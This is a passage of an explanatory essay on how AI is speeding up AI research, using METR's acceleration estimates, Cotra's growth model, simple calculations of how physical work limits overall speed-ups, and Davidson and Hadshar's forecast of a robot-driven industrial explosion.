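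METR's main published evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

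The estimate is uncertain, because other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the case. Still, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. The size of the effect also surprised some experts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

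A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her model, AI ability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Both grow exponentially, so their growth rates add up. If better algorithms used to supply a share s of the total growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the total requires algorithms to improve

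(1 + s) / s

times as fast. This comes to 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration, and AI's share of it, are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so if computing power for experiments stays fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast would then require labour to speed up 4 to 9 times. Because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, she puts today's figure for the labour speed-up at perhaps 10, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

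None of this required a new visual ability, since AI research happens mostly in code. An AI system may look at a chart or a screenshot, but it can usually get the numbers behind the chart as text. The most effective training also favours work in code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this has worked well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear.

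The next obstacle may be judgement, which better vision would not provide. In METR's original tests, the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled every four months. Newsroom America reports that an update in November 2026 found some abilities still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is a similar problem, because it takes months to learn whether the choice was good.

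METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this extends one year's trend a long way. If an intelligence explosion begins this way, AI that writes code will have started it, with vision playing at most a supporting role.

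### Physical work as a limit

AI research depends on things that no program can write, such as chips, data centres and electricity. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a fifth of all the work behind AI progress is physical, and that nothing can speed it up until machines can see and act. If everything else goes k times faster, the whole goes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/k)

times faster. With k = 10 the result is 3.6, and with k = 100 it is 4.8. Even if the rest of the work took no time at all, the whole could go only five times faster, because the physical fifth would take as long as before. An online discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa applies the same reasoning to programming. If half of a team's time goes on other work that the team cannot do without, even instant coding can at most double its output.

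Now suppose that robots with good vision do the physical fifth four times faster. If the rest of the work still goes at its old speed, the whole speeds up by only 18 percent:

1 / (0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.18.

If the rest already goes ten times faster, the same robots raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 7.7:

1 / (0.05 + 0.08) ≈ 7.7.

Machine vision would therefore matter most after AI had sped up everything else, much as sharper eyes made more difference in Cambrian seas that already had predators. In this example, vision amplifies an acceleration that started without it.

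The fivefold ceiling assumes that nothing can replace the physical work. Cotra's kind of model allows some replacement. If physical work has a weight of one fifth in such a model, making the rest k times faster makes the whole k^0.8 times faster, with no ceiling. That is 6.3 times faster for k = 10 and about 40 times for k = 100. Real projects probably fall between these two cases. Engineers can waste fewer attempts by simulating a new chip thousands of times first, but the chip still has to be made.

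How much vision would help depends on why the work is slow. A robot that can find a test tube and read a label could prepare biology experiments all night, but the cells would still take days to grow. Chip factories already move wafers automatically and inspect them with cameras, but each wafer still takes about three months because it goes through hundreds of steps. General-purpose robots would probably help more with building, equipping and repairing the factories, since a new one takes years to complete.

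Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe what might happen if AI removed these limits. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and call their paper a rough note. Their industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start after an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly, because physical tasks vary more than AI research tasks, data about them costs more to collect, and real-world obstacles slow progress. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, but would need years to manufacture millions of robots.

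In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI needs to see but does not need robots. Workers carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI watches what they do, advises them and coordinates large projects. They estimate that this could double each worker's output and triple that of organisations, and that twice as many people might do physical work once AI had taken over office jobs. Multiplying these gains gives a twelvefold increase, which they round to about ten. The estimate assumes that average workers and firms can come close to the best ones, and that workers will accept constant surveillance, which many would surely resist.

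Robots then take over the physical work, and eventually they build their own replacements. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively suggest that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, even with today's physical technology, if AI did all the thinking. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they expect one to five doublings before the growth rate itself doubles. If it took three, the first three doublings would take 3 years, the next three 1.5 years and the three after that 0.75 years, so there would be 512 times as many robots after little more than five years. The extra factories could also supply chips and energy, which would speed up AI research.

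Others expect a shorter delay between AI that can do mental work and AI that can do physical work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that the second could soon follow the first because the machinery it needs is relatively straightforward to build, and that physical output would then double roughly every year. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

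Both forecasts reverse the order of events in the Cambrian argument, because intelligence comes first and then produces machines that see and act well. Under either forecast, an industrial explosion should become visible when the stock of factory robots doubles in one or two years, compared with about seven years for its last doubling.
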